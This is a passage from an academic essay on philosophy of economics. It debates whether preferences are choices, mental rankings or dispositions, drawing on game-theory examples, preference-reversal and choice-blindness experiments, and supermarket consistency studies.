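People can also be wrong about what an option is. In Beck's example, taken from Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. An economist who concluded that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about what he will eat next. Beliefs about other people matter as well. Guala imagines two neighbours who give nothing towards the neighbourhood's Christmas fair. Tony gives nothing because he thinks nobody else will, and he is sorry that there will be no fair, while Vincent gives nothing because he hates Christmas fairs. If the other neighbours started to contribute, Tony might join them, but Vincent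 would not.

The problem does not arise in demand theory, where economists usually assume that consumers know everything relevant about the goods on offer. Beth and Carla, for example, know what apples and pears are and what they cost. Houthakker's and Afriat's theorems therefore still hold, but an economist can use them to recover people's preferences only if she can take their beliefs as given. Beck adds that many economic models of uncertain choice represent beliefs separately, by a function that gives the agent's degree of confidence in each possibility. In those models, the utility function alone is not enough to predict what the agent will choose.

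### Describing the options as the agent sees them

A defender of the choice reading can count beliefs among the circumstances of a choice. Someone then prefers Vesuvio if they would go there when they believe both restaurants are open. Guala thinks this is sensible science but defeats the purpose of behaviourism, because it relies on the kind of psychological concept behaviourists wanted to eliminate.

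Thoma accepts that economists need beliefs, and calls her position a limited mentalism. Economists have to know how an agent sees her options, but her preferences are still nothing more than her choices, actual or hypothetical, among the options so described. This does not defeat Thoma's purpose, which is to let economists stay silent about what motivates people. As Beck reports, she sets two conditions on how economists should describe an agent's options:

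1. The description should fit what the agent believes about the actions open to her and their consequences, provided that those beliefs are consistent with one another.
2. It should include any feature she perceives that affects her choices, meaning that in some situation she would choose differently depending on whether she believed the feature was present.

By the first condition, Sam chose a spoonful of avocado cream, and Tony chose from a list of restaurants that did not include Vesuvio. Tony's choice therefore reveals no preference between Vesuvio and Bella Napoli. If he learns next week that Vesuvio is open and goes there, his two choices are consistent, because he made the second from a longer list. By the second condition, an economist should mention that a restaurant has a wood-fired oven if Tony would eat elsewhere without one, but can leave out the colour of the tablecloths if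 it never makes a difference to him.

Hausman objects that Tony and Vincent then no longer make the same choice. Vincent chooses to eat at Bella Napoli when he could have eaten at Vesuvio, while Tony chooses to eat there believing that he could not eat at Vesuvio. An observer who saw both men walk in could not tell which choice either had made, so nobody can identify even an actual choice just by watching. The objection does not refute Thoma, who has already admitted that economists need to take beliefs into account.

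Hausman also argues that economists must rely on preferences in the mental sense to find out what people believe. Even if we ask Tony whether Vesuvio is open, we have to assume that he wants to tell us the truth. Hausman allows that Thoma can reply that economists don't need a theory of how we discover beliefs and can take beliefs as given, much as they do prices.

Beck objects to Thoma's condition on which features to include in the description of an option. He asks why economists should include exactly those features that would change the agent's choice. The obvious explanation is that the agent cares about them. The philosopher Roberto Fumagalli has proposed that economists may include a feature if they can show that the agent's preferences track it. Beck argues that if Thoma's condition always selects the same features as Fumagalli's, the two proposals differ only in wording, and Thoma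 is relying on the motives she had tried to exclude.

Beck's argument does not quite establish this. A doctor can learn that a patient reacts to peanuts without knowing what in her body causes the reaction. Similarly, an economist could in principle discover that the oven matters to Tony by changing what he believes about it and seeing where he eats. She would need to know his beliefs and choices, but not his motives. In practice, nobody can test every feature of a restaurant, so she would have to start from a guess about what Tony wants. Thoma acknowledges that someone who models a choice has probably thought about which desires the chooser might have. Economists may therefore need ideas about motives to find the right description, even if the preference they end up with is only a pattern of choice.

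### Choices that nobody has made

Hausman has never had to choose between bran flakes and toast with marmalade. Thoma allows that an economist who says Hausman prefers the toast might mean that he does, or would, choose it when only those two are available. The economist might also mean that whenever both are available, Hausman does not, or would not, choose the bran flakes.

If only actual choices count, both versions are wrong. Hausman has never had to choose between toast and bran flakes, and we can't conclude anything about his tastes from that. Yet the first version implies that he does not prefer the toast, because he has never chosen it over bran flakes. The second implies that he prefers each to the other, because he has never chosen either one when he could have had the other.

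Thoma therefore seems to need hypothetical choices. Hausman replies that a hypothetical choice is a prediction about a choice, not a choice itself. Anyone who predicts that the agent would take the toast must attribute to him a present disposition to take it if he believed he could have either option. Hausman accepts that dispositions need not be mental, but he holds that a disposition to choose, which depends on what the agent believes, is already a mental preference.

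This is a strong argument against the claim that preferences are observable, but it gives weaker support to Hausman's view that preferences are total evaluations. When Tony refused the pepperoni pizza out of habit, he too was disposed to choose in a certain way given his beliefs, but he wasn't weighing anything up. Only Hausman's later, thinner sense of "evaluation" covers Tony's case.

Thoma could also distinguish what a statement is about from what makes it true. Just as Guala's cooks could say that salt would dissolve without knowing about ions, an economist could say what Hausman would eat without mentioning the state of mind that would lead him to eat it. Whether that is enough depends on whether economists also want to explain his choice.

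### Whether anyone ranks such detailed options

The evaluative reading also has difficulty describing options. When Thoma drinks coffee one morning and tea before a meeting the next, her flatmate cannot explain both choices by saying that she prefers one drink to the other. He also cannot say that she is indifferent, because he knows that on either day she would have gone to a little more trouble to get the drink she wanted if he had misplaced it, whereas an indifferent person would have taken whichever was easier.

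To find a consistent preference, the flatmate has to describe the options in more detail. He needs to include whether she has an important meeting, and probably also whether she is short of time, whether they are running low on milk, how good the coffee in the house is, and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is visiting. Even if each of these five features had only two values, there would be 32 kinds of morning and therefore 64 options, such as tea on a rushed morning with a meeting and plenty of milk. A complete ranking would have to cover 2,016 pairs.

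Thoma does not believe that people have attitudes to options like these. On the first morning, the coffee drinker is half asleep and thinks only of how good the coffee will taste. She drinks it intentionally and for a reason, and it may well be the best choice given everything she wants. If she had a meeting, she would remember it, and that would stop her from reaching for the coffee. Her choices can therefore be consistent without her weighing all the features together. Psychologists have proposed similar mechanisms. In one, a person attends to one aspect of an option at a time and chooses as soon as her running assessment passes a threshold, so she may never consider the other aspects.

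Thoma also thinks that detailed preferences would explain very little even if people had them. If we asked a child why he swapped one picture card for another and he answered "because I preferred it", we would assume he was making fun of us. We wanted to know whether the new card was prettier, completed a set or would help him in a game. People usually explain choices by such broad likes and wants, as the flatmate does when she says she drank tea to stay calm for her meeting. Thoma argues that we can infer these wants from a pattern of choices just as well as from a pattern of mental preferences. She concludes that the evaluative reading explains nothing more than the choice reading does and, unlike it, leaves out the half-asleep coffee drinker.

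Hausman, who treats such complete rankings as an idealisation, answers that people's choices are no more detailed than their preferences. All Thoma actually does is drink coffee one day and tea the next. An economist who has watched her for weeks and knows about the meetings will still be surprised when a sore throat leads her to drink tea on a quiet morning. The choice reading therefore needs the same idealisation as Hausman's reading.

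The 64 options support his view, because each morning she chooses only between coffee and tea as things stand that day. Even if she lived through every kind of morning, her choices would settle only 32 of the 2,016 pairs. Thoma can fill some of the gaps with hypothetical choices, since it may be true that the person choosing would drink tea if she had a sore throat, even if she has never thought about it. But this would be true because of some feature of her, and a defender of mental preferences can say that this feature, rather than a conscious ranking, is her preference.

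In line with functionalism, Beck identifies the preference with the whole mechanism behind the agent's choices, conscious or not. Thoma anticipated this proposal and grants that the mechanism in some sense weighs enjoyment against nerves. But she sees no reason to suppose that the weighing produces a preference, which then produces a choice, when it could produce the choice directly. If the extra step explains nothing, economists should leave it out.

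Beck replies that the gain appears when we look at many choices instead of one. Suppose the flatmate had seen the drinker only on mornings without meetings. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit everything he saw and perfectly summarise her actual choices, but it would misdescribe the mechanism behind them, because it rules out a mechanism that responds to meetings. This counts against the view that preferences are actual choices, but much less against Thoma's view, since she can also say that the function is wrong because the drinker *would* choose tea before a meeting.

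By this stage the two sides agree about most of the facts. Thoma accepts that economists must know what people believe and that some inner process, perhaps an unconscious one, produces their choices. Hausman accepts that people lack the detailed rankings the theory attributes to them, and Beck accepts that citing a preference tells us little about why someone chose a single cup of coffee. They still disagree about whether "preference" in an economic model refers to the inner process or only to what the person would choose because of it.

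Both positions are harder to defend if people's attitudes are vague. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, points out that economists model people's attitudes as precise when they are often fuzzy. A person with a sore throat, an important meeting and very good coffee in the house may have no settled view about what to drink. In that case, there may also be no fact about which drink she would choose until she is standing in the kitchen.

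## Whether game theory and explanation need mental preferences

The coffee drinker gets whichever drink she chooses. In a game, as economists use the word, each person's result also depends on what others choose, so players care about outcomes that they cannot choose alone. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argued that economists cannot avoid referring to states of mind, and that attempts to apply the choice reading to games make this especially clear.

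### A proposal of marriage

Hausman takes an example from *Pride and Prejudice*. Darcy can propose to Elizabeth or say nothing, and if he proposes, she accepts or refuses. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, he gives the outcomes these ordinal utilities:

| | Darcy | Elizabeth |
|---|---|---|
| Darcy says nothing | 2 | 2 |
| He proposes and she accepts | 3 | 1 |
| He proposes and she refuses | 1 | 3 |

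Game theorists often solve such a game by starting at the end, a method called backward induction. If Darcy proposes, Elizabeth will refuse, because she ranks refusing above accepting. Darcy is therefore choosing between being refused and staying silent, and if he foresees her answer, he will say nothing.

This reasoning relies on Darcy's preference for being accepted over being refused, although only Elizabeth can choose between those outcomes. If his preferences are his actual choices, he has no such preference, and nobody can fill in his column. The reasoning also relies on Elizabeth's answer to a proposal. If Darcy says nothing, she never gives an answer, yet he stays silent because of the answer he expects.

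In the novel, Darcy proposes to Elizabeth because he wrongly expects her to accept. An observer who inferred his preferences from the result would conclude that he would rather be refused than say nothing, when in fact he would rather say nothing.

Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, makes a similar point with a slightly larger game. The first player goes left or right. After left, the second player chooses between outcomes A and D, and after right, between B and C.

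| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Second player | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The first player likes B best, but she goes left because the second player would choose C if she went right. He then chooses A over D. With four outcomes, each player has six pairs to rank, which makes twelve comparisons. The observer has seen a direct choice for only one of them, the second player's between A and D.

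### Binmore's one-person problems

Binmore does not infer payoffs from people's moves in the game itself. His main example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by playing Hawk whatever the other does, but both do better if both play Dove than if both play Hawk. Adam's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
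| Adam plays Hawk | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Binmore asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Dove. Adam then faces a one-person problem, since Eve has nothing left to decide. If he would choose Hawk, the theorist gives Hawk the larger payoff in that column. Binmore then asks what Adam would do if he knew that Eve had chosen Hawk. If he would again choose Hawk, his choice doesn't depend on what he knows about Eve's move. Binmore concludes that a consistent Adam will also play Hawk in the game, where he has to guess her move.

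This gives payoffs a meaning in terms of choice, but Adam's answers to the two questions establish only two of his six comparisons, 4 over 3 and 2 over 1. They do not show that he prefers both playing Dove to both playing Hawk. If he had the opposite preference, his answers could be the same, but the game would not be a dilemma. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, adds that each player in this game prefers the other to cooperate, which is also something the player cannot choose.

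Binmore could imagine further one-person problems in which Adam chooses directly among the outcomes. This is easy when the outcomes are sums of money, because an experimenter can offer Adam a choice between 3 for each player and 2 for each. It is much harder in Darcy's case. If a magician let Darcy decide whether Elizabeth accepts him, Darcy might not value an acceptance in which she had no say, so he would no longer be choosing between the outcomes of the original game.

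Lehtinen argues that a theorist who wants to reproduce an outcome outside the game must know what the player cares about. Binmore answers that the consequences of a choice can be states of mind, such as the state of having an umbrella on a wet day. Critics complain that describing consequences this way makes the theory tautological. Binmore (2009) replies in *Rational Decisions*: "what could be better when one's aim is to find an uncontroversial framework?" But a theorist who describes consequences as states of mind has to know something about the player's mind, even if she defines preferences among those consequences by choice.

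Lehtinen accepts that payoffs can represent what players *would* choose in imagined one-person problems, but he objects that this provides no method for finding out what anyone's payoffs are. Hausman's argument therefore refutes the view that preferences are actual choices, but not the view that they are hypothetical choices.

### What a cooperator shows

On Binmore's view, if someone plays Dove in a supposed prisoner's dilemma, the theorist has described the game wrongly, because a player in a real prisoner's dilemma would have played Hawk.

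Lehtinen agrees that a rational player in this game plays Hawk, but he derives this from an assumption about rationality. Let p be the probability that Eve plays Dove. Adam's expected payoff is 4p + 2(1 − p) = 2p + 2 from Hawk and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from Dove. Hawk is better by 1 whatever p is, so Adam will choose it if he maximises expected utility. But he could have exactly the preferences in the table, reason badly and play Dove. Binmore's account does not allow for such a mistake, because the theorist cannot assign utilities to a player whose choices are inconsistent.

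Binmore does not extend this argument to backward induction. He points out that if theorists may choose the payoffs after seeing the behaviour, backward induction fits any behaviour in a finite game whose players can see all earlier moves. For example, Darcy's proposal would fit if we decided that he preferred being refused to staying silent after all. Lehtinen asks why the same kind of argument should then be acceptable for the prisoner's dilemma.

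The question affects how we interpret experiments. According to Binmore, about half of inexperienced subjects cooperate when they play the prisoner's dilemma once. The experimenter knows how much money each outcome pays, but not how the subjects rank the outcomes. The subjects may cooperate because they care about more than their own money or because they are irrational, or game theorists may be wrong about how rational people play.

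Suppose the payoffs in the table are dollars, and Adam values each dollar Eve gets at a fraction α of one of his own. The table shows his utilities.

| | Eve plays Dove | Eve plays Hawk |
|---|---|---|
| Adam plays Dove | 3 + 3α | 1 + 4α |
| Adam plays Hawk | 4 + α | 2 + 2α |

If α is greater than ½, Dove is better for Adam in both columns. When Adam cares this much about Eve, he is not in a prisoner's dilemma, so his cooperation is not evidence against game theory. But an experimenter who infers α from his cooperation has assumed that he maximises his utility, so she cannot use the same choice to test that assumption. Lehtinen makes this point about the ultimatum game experiments of Joseph Henrich and colleagues. In this game, one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing.

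The experimenter needs a second game. Suppose Adam's α is 0.6 and the reward for playing Hawk against Dove rises from 4 to 5. If he expects Eve to play Dove, he should switch to Hawk, because Hawk now gives him 5.6 and Dove gives him 4.8. If he keeps playing Dove, the experimenter is wrong about his α, about what he cares about or expects, or about how he chooses.

Herbert Gintis thinks such experiments have mainly taught economists what people's preferences are about. He holds that people care about other players' payoffs and about how the game proceeds, and that rationality can still be understood as having consistent preferences (Gintis 2005). Binmore is more sceptical, because subjects' behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma changes markedly as they gain experience, so a utility function fitted to a beginner's choices will not predict how she plays later. He suggests that beginners may be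 unconsciously following a social norm that suits repeated dealings. Lehtinen replies that this hypothesis is as psychological as the hypothesis that people care about others.

Economists can also test game theory without first measuring anyone's payoffs. *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences* (Ray and Zhou 2000) derives conditions under which observed outcomes could come from players with fixed preferences who would choose their best option at every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. The test compares a game with versions of it that have fewer options. Suppose Elizabeth refuses when Darcy can only propose, and Darcy says nothing when she can only refuse. He should then also say nothing in the full game. If he proposes, no fixed preferences fit all three observations.

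Such a test uses only choices, but the researcher has to assume something about what the players know. Ray and Zhou's conditions apply to games of complete information, in which players know one another's preferences. Darcy would fail the test because he is mistaken about Elizabeth's preferences, even if he chooses well given what he believes.

### Explaining a choice by a preference

If preferring is choosing, it seems circular to say that Ana took the soup because she preferred it. Gul and Pesendorfer come close to inviting this objection when they call "utility maximization" and "choice" synonymous, in a line Hausman (2011) quotes in *Revealed-Preference Theory*. Critics also object that such an explanation gives no cause, since an event cannot cause itself.

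The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh has answered these objections in two ways. *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) argues that both objections rely on a view of explanation that defenders of the choice reading should reject. These defenders should instead hold that we explain facts by unifying them, which means deriving many facts from a few general patterns. For example, one formula gives Conor's choice from every menu of Coke and Pepsi mixtures, so we could explain a particular choice by deriving it from the formula, which connects it with all the others. This is not circular, because Conor could have made a choice that showed the formula to be wrong.

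But the formula fits equally well whether Conor likes the taste of Coke or is following somebody's instructions. To change what he drinks, we would need to know which is true. Unification will therefore not satisfy anyone who thinks an explanation should identify causes.

Vredenburgh's second answer, in *Causal explanation and revealed preferences*, is that preferences understood as dispositions do cause things. She assumes roughly that one thing causes another if intervening on the first, while holding other causes fixed, would change the second. Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated housing. Two groups, which she calls dogs and cats, live on the squares of a grid. Each animal stays where it is if at least a threshold proportion of its neighbours are its own kind, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square that meets the threshold. When the groups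 are about equal in size, thresholds below one third produce a random pattern and thresholds above one third produce segregation.

The threshold is a rule of behaviour, and the model doesn't include the animals' reasons for following it. Among people, one resident might move because he is racist, and another because she wants diverse neighbours but doesn't want to be in a small minority. If they have the same threshold, the neighbourhood ends up the same. Vredenburgh concludes that the disposition sometimes explains a housing pattern better than any of the motives behind the disposition, because the explanation still holds when the motives change.

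The model is deliberately simple, and she uses it only to show that such explanations are possible. She also concedes that a person's reasons usually explain a single choice better than a disposition does. If we know why a woman moved house, we may be able to tell whether she would like a kind of neighbourhood she has never been offered.

Beck doubts that appealing to interventions can rescue the choice reading. Suppose a woman chooses coffee over tea. She also prefers a coin toss that gives her coffee on heads to one that gives her tea on heads, with nothing on tails in either case. Economists usually assume that these preferences go together. Now suppose someone jogs her arm, so that she picks up the tea. If her preference were simply her choice, the jog would have changed it, and she should now choose the coin toss for tea. But she still wants coffee, so she will choose the coin toss for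 coffee. To change both choices, we have to change whatever underlies them.

This is a good argument against identifying preferences with single acts of choice, but Vredenburgh imagines changing a lasting disposition. Beck asks how a view that lets interventions reach a person's inner workings would differ from functionalism. Vredenburgh replies that functionalists attribute mental states to things that intuitively have none. This reply gives a reason not to call the disposition mental, but it doesn't show that nothing inside the person is responsible for it.

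Beck's own account of how preferences explain choices uses the idea of a program explanation, which Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit introduced in 1990. For example, a sealed flask of water cracks because the water is boiling. Particular molecules broke the glass, but because the water was boiling, others would have broken it if those had not. Similarly, a preference for coffee ensures that some inner process or other will lead the woman to choose coffee. When we learn her preference, we learn something about the cause of her choice, because we can rule out every process that would not have produced the choices that go with that preference. Beck argues that defenders of the choice reading cannot give explanations of this kind, since they refuse to say anything about the processes behind choices.

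He is right if preferences are only the choices people have made. But if we know that the coffee drinker *would* take tea before a meeting, we can rule out any process that ignores meetings, whether or not we call this disposition a state of mind. Schelling's threshold likewise lets us rule out any process in which a resident below it would stay put. Program explanations therefore require something lasting in the person that covers choices she has not made, but they do not require a conscious ranking.

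### Predicting choices from new options

Economists usually predict choices from new menus by fitting a utility function to choices from old ones. This method suits Conor's case, because a new mixture of Coke and Pepsi differs from the old ones only in its quantities.

Hausman uses voting to show what past choices leave out. If the candidates used to be P and Q and are now R and S, past votes help to predict the next one only to the extent that they are evidence of what voters think of the new candidates' policies and personalities. Suppose Ines voted three times for P, who promised a tram line and a library, over Q, who promised neither. R now promises only the tram line and S only the library. Ines could have voted for P whichever project she preferred, so we cannot tell from her votes whether she will choose R or S.

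More votes might settle the question if Ines had also faced candidates who promised only one of the projects. Hausman's case therefore shows that we have to interpret past choices as evidence of what she wants from the winner, not that they are useless. Her vote has never decided an election, since a single vote rarely does. If she thinks her favourite has no chance, she may vote for someone else.

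A record of choices can mislead even when it is consistent. Lehtinen imagines a man who loathes milk but drinks it at two dinners with a group of Bedouins because he has heard that refusing it would be extremely impolite. If we describe his options only as milk or no milk, he chose milk both times, so we would expect him to drink it at home in Germany, where he always refuses it. We would make a better prediction if we had asked him why he drank it.

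What people say is most useful in cases like these, where the options or circumstances are new. Election forecasters use opinion polls because voters have never chosen between the candidates before. Beck similarly argues that, among Guala's neighbours who give nothing to the Christmas fair, Tony's regret is a reason to expect that he would give if others did. A defender of the choice reading could wait to see whether Tony gives when others do, but Beck thinks this defender would struggle to explain why his regret was evidence beforehand.

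Information about beliefs can be just as important. When Donald Trump won the 2016 election, shares in private prisons rose sharply because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing such prisons. Investors wanted higher returns both before and after the result, so predicting the rise from their earlier trades would have required knowing how the news would change their expectations.

Economists gain less from attributing motives to people when several motives fit the same behaviour. For example, beginners who cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma may be acting out of concern for others or unconsciously following a norm. Binmore complains that naming one of these motives has not helped anyone predict how the same people play once they have experience. When shoppers buy familiar goods at known prices, their beliefs are seldom in doubt, so an economist may predict their purchases well enough from receipts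 alone.

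## Whether a stable ranking lies behind people's choices

Economists can predict purchases from old receipts only if something about the shopper stays the same between purchases, whether a pattern of choice, a ranking or a disposition. One test is to ask people about the same preference by two methods and see whether their answers agree.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The two bets below are worth almost the same on average.

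| | Chance of winning | Win | Otherwise lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% | $4 | $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% | $16 | $2 | $3.94 |

Someone who would rather play a safe bet than a long shot should also put a higher price on the safe bet. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) tested this with 173 male students. The students picked one bet from each of several such pairs and, after an hour of other work, named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. No money was at stake. They picked the safe bet about half the time, but in 83 percent of those cases they asked a higher price for the long shot. When they picked the long shot, they priced the safe bet higher only 6 percent of the time.

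Random slips cannot explain this. Suppose each student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident when choosing or pricing. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295 to fit the results, but it can never be more than 0.25.

They proposed instead that people use information about a bet differently in the two tasks. Someone setting a price starts from the amount she could win and lowers it to allow for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. The safe bet needs hardly any adjustment, so she overprices only the long shot. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets and buying prices instead of selling prices, supports this explanation. The more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's, the more students offered a higher price for the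 long shot than for the safe bet, but this difference did not affect which bet they chose. The difference in possible losses affected their choices but not their prices.

In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money. Each student stated a price for each bet, and a roulette wheel then determined an offer. He had to sell if the offer was at least his price, so he did best by stating what the bet was worth to him. Eleven of the 14 still reversed at least once. In a transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, one student three times chose a near-certain 400 points over an 11 in 36 chance of 1,600. His final prices were 400 for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. If he acted on all his answers, an experimenter could sell him the long shot for 550, swap it for the safe bet and buy that back for 400, leaving him with neither bet and 150 fewer points. Of the 11 students interviewed afterwards,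 six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this money pump, and two refused to change anything.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results as applied to economics. They listed possible flaws in the experiments, such as weak incentives, confused subjects and the experimenters being psychologists, and designed their own experiments to remove them. Reversals were at least as common with real money as without it. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found reversals among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, including on bets that lose money on average.

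### Constructed preferences and distorted ones

Slovic later concluded that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, and he and Lichtenstein included their 1971 paper in a collection called *The Construction of Preference*. A request for a price makes people think in dollars, so the prize counts for more than it does when they choose. On this view, many of the students had no ranking of the two bets before the experiment, so neither their choices nor their prices misrepresented one. People can still have some settled preferences, such as preferring more money to less.

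The rival view is that the students did have a ranking, but one of the tasks distorted it. Their comments support both views. One student who had overpriced a long shot said, "I'm afraid I wasn't thinking of the 7 to 29", meaning his odds of winning. He seems to have noticed a mistake. Another said he had used "two different models" for choosing and pricing, and wouldn't change them. The students who gave in to persuasion may have corrected an error or formed a new preference during the interview.

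Reversals are a serious problem for the choice reading, because naming a selling price in the third experiment committed a person to a choice. The student with the 550-point long shot treated it as worth more than the safe bet, yet chose the safe bet. No single utility function fits both facts. An economist can restore consistency by treating "the long shot when naming a price" as a separate option, but then cannot use people's prices to predict their choices.

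A defender of the evaluative reading can say that the students had gaps in their rankings, as Hausman expects of real people. But the students were comparing bets whose prizes and probabilities they knew, not complete states of the world, and most rated their preference as stronger than "slight". It is also hard to count the form of the question among the considerations they weighed, since few people would think it relevant to the value of a bet.

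The dispositional view accommodates these reversals best. Sugar has a stable disposition to dissolve in water but not in oil. Similarly, the student may have one lasting disposition to take the safe bet when choosing and another to ask more for the long shot when selling. His answers hardly changed over three rounds, and Lichtenstein and Slovic predicted the direction of the reversals. The drawback of this response is that "he prefers the safe bet" is no longer true or false until we specify the task. If every new way of asking required a new disposition, we could not predict his answer to a question asked in a new way, just as the owner of the second cleaning robot cannot predict what it will do when she adds a room.

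### Defending a choice one did not make

If people choose by consulting a ranking, we might expect them to notice when they get the option they ranked lower. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

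Participants noticed the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials, or 13 percent. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26 percent. They noticed no more often when the two faces were less alike. Their explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations of real ones. Some of the reasons could apply only to the face they had rejected, as when someone who picked a blonde woman gives dark hair as the reason. Other reasons fitted only the face they had chosen, so some trace of the first choice remained. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness.

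Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, suspected that many people notice the swap but say nothing, perhaps because they assume they pressed the wrong key or don't want to contradict the experimenter. They ran two computer versions of the experiment with a total of 64 participants and measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, whether or not the participant reported anything, and some participants later identified swaps they had not mentioned. This is good evidence that the original experiment overstated how often people are fooled. It does not show that everyone who stayed silent knew about the swap, because pupils can respond to things people are not aware of. Some of the comparisons also included few people.

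*Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a replication in Singapore, in which participants noticed 16.9 percent of swaps at once. When they rated the faces again within minutes, their preferences had moved towards the faces they believed they had chosen, but the shift did not last for days or weeks. These results fit both the idea that people construct preferences partly by explaining them and the idea that they have a more durable attitude that returns.

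Choice blindness counts most against the version of the evaluative reading on which people have a ranking they can inspect. It is compatible with the choice reading, because the participants did choose one face over the other before the swap, and it counts little against the view that preferences are dispositions or unconscious mechanisms. It also weakens the case for asking people about their motives, a method that several defenders of mental preferences recommend. Dietrich and List suggested asking the guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake whether he cares about manners or approval, but he might give a sincere and fluent answer that has little to do with why he took it.

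### How consistent shoppers are

Choices about faces and unfamiliar bets may be a poor test of whether people have settled preferences. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined two years of monthly meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 regular customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. Only 15.5 percent satisfied the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Most of the others came close, and the average Afriat score was 0.946 out of 1. Simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets at random scored much lower.

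Chen and colleagues ran a stricter test and got a less favourable result. They shuffled each customer's budget shares for meat and vegetables between months. Only 23 percent of customers had records that were clearly more consistent than the shuffled versions. The rest did not necessarily choose at random, because someone who spends the same shares every month will score well before and after shuffling. A high score may therefore reflect a steady habit rather than a considered response to prices.

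The same customers also made 22 choices in an experiment, dividing tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out. Their average consistency score was 0.941, but customers who were more consistent in the experiment were no more consistent in the supermarket. If the scores measured a general ability to follow one's own ranking, they should have been correlated. The result is still compatible with stable preferences in each setting, since people may find one kind of choice harder than the other.

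Chen and colleagues also found signs that preferences vary with circumstances. Purchases made at mealtimes and at other times were harder to fit with a single utility function than two random halves of the same purchases. The same was true of discounted and undiscounted purchases. The differences were small, which suggests that a context-dependent disposition need not be very unstable. In the experiment, scores rose from 0.967 in the first half to 0.981 in the second. This fits Plott's 1996 proposal that people discover their preferences through practice and reflection, but participants might equally have settled on a simple rule and applied it more consistently.

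We learn less from shoppers passing such a test when there are more goods. In *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, Crawford and Tian (2026) proved that, for a fixed number of shopping trips, the share of all possible purchases that satisfies the generalised axiom approaches 100 percent as goods are added. A violation requires a circle, and at least one step in any circle requires the shopper to spend unusually heavily on goods with particular relative prices. Few ways of dividing a budget among many goods do this. In simulations based on real grocery prices, with ten trips, 95 percent of possible behaviour passed once there were 11 goods. A shopper choosing among many goods can therefore pass without having any ranking. The test of meat and vegetables avoids this problem because it involves only two goods.

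Real households still often violate the axiom when there are many goods, perhaps because they concentrate their spending instead of spreading it at random. In the grocery data used by *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026), 396 of 494 households did so within 26 weeks. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, treat such violations as failures to follow one's own preferences. They examined the daily purchases of 1,664 Danish households, product by product, and estimated that inconsistency cost the average household about half its day-to-day budget. Households that reported stress or worry about money chose more consistently than others in similar circumstances.

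Crawford and Pless argue that if the violations were artefacts of detailed data, they would not vary with people's feelings in this way. That is a good reason to think that consistency depends on something about the shopper, such as how closely she attends to prices, but it is weaker evidence of a true ranking. A worried shopper may follow her existing preferences more carefully, or form preferences on the spot by a more uniform method. Also, a household that wanted a change from last week's dinner could look as if it had wasted money.

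### The rational agent inside

The idea of a true ranking distorted by error matters most to economists who want to advise people or governments. If someone's choices conflict, these economists try to work out what she would have chosen with full attention, information and self-control. Hausman calls this preference purification. Han Bleichrodt and colleagues proposed a version in 2001 for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers, removes the effects of loss aversion and misjudged probabilities, and uses what is left to choose the treatment.

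Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this method treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists can describe the shell, which includes limited attention and sensitivity to wording. Economists assume that the agent inside would reason its way to a consistent ranking, but nobody has described this reasoning or shown that it would produce one.

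To test the assumption that a stable ranking lies behind people's choices, Infante and colleagues imagine a cafeteria where customers choose more of whatever the manager displays prominently. Joe, an ordinary customer, is more likely to take cream cake if it is at the front. SuperReasoner is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. It is hard to see why the cake's position would make no difference to him. If seeing the cake makes Joe want it more, he has not miscalculated or forgotten anything, so better reasoning need not remove the effect. Similarly, students valued a coffee mug at a median of $7.12 when they owned it and $3.12 when they could choose between the mug and money. The gap looks unreasonable, but it does not show which price is the mistake.

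Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. A household that overpays for identical electricity is making a mistake, because everyone can agree that the cheaper tariff is better. Their objection applies to choices with no such outside standard, as with the mug, the cake and probably the two bets.

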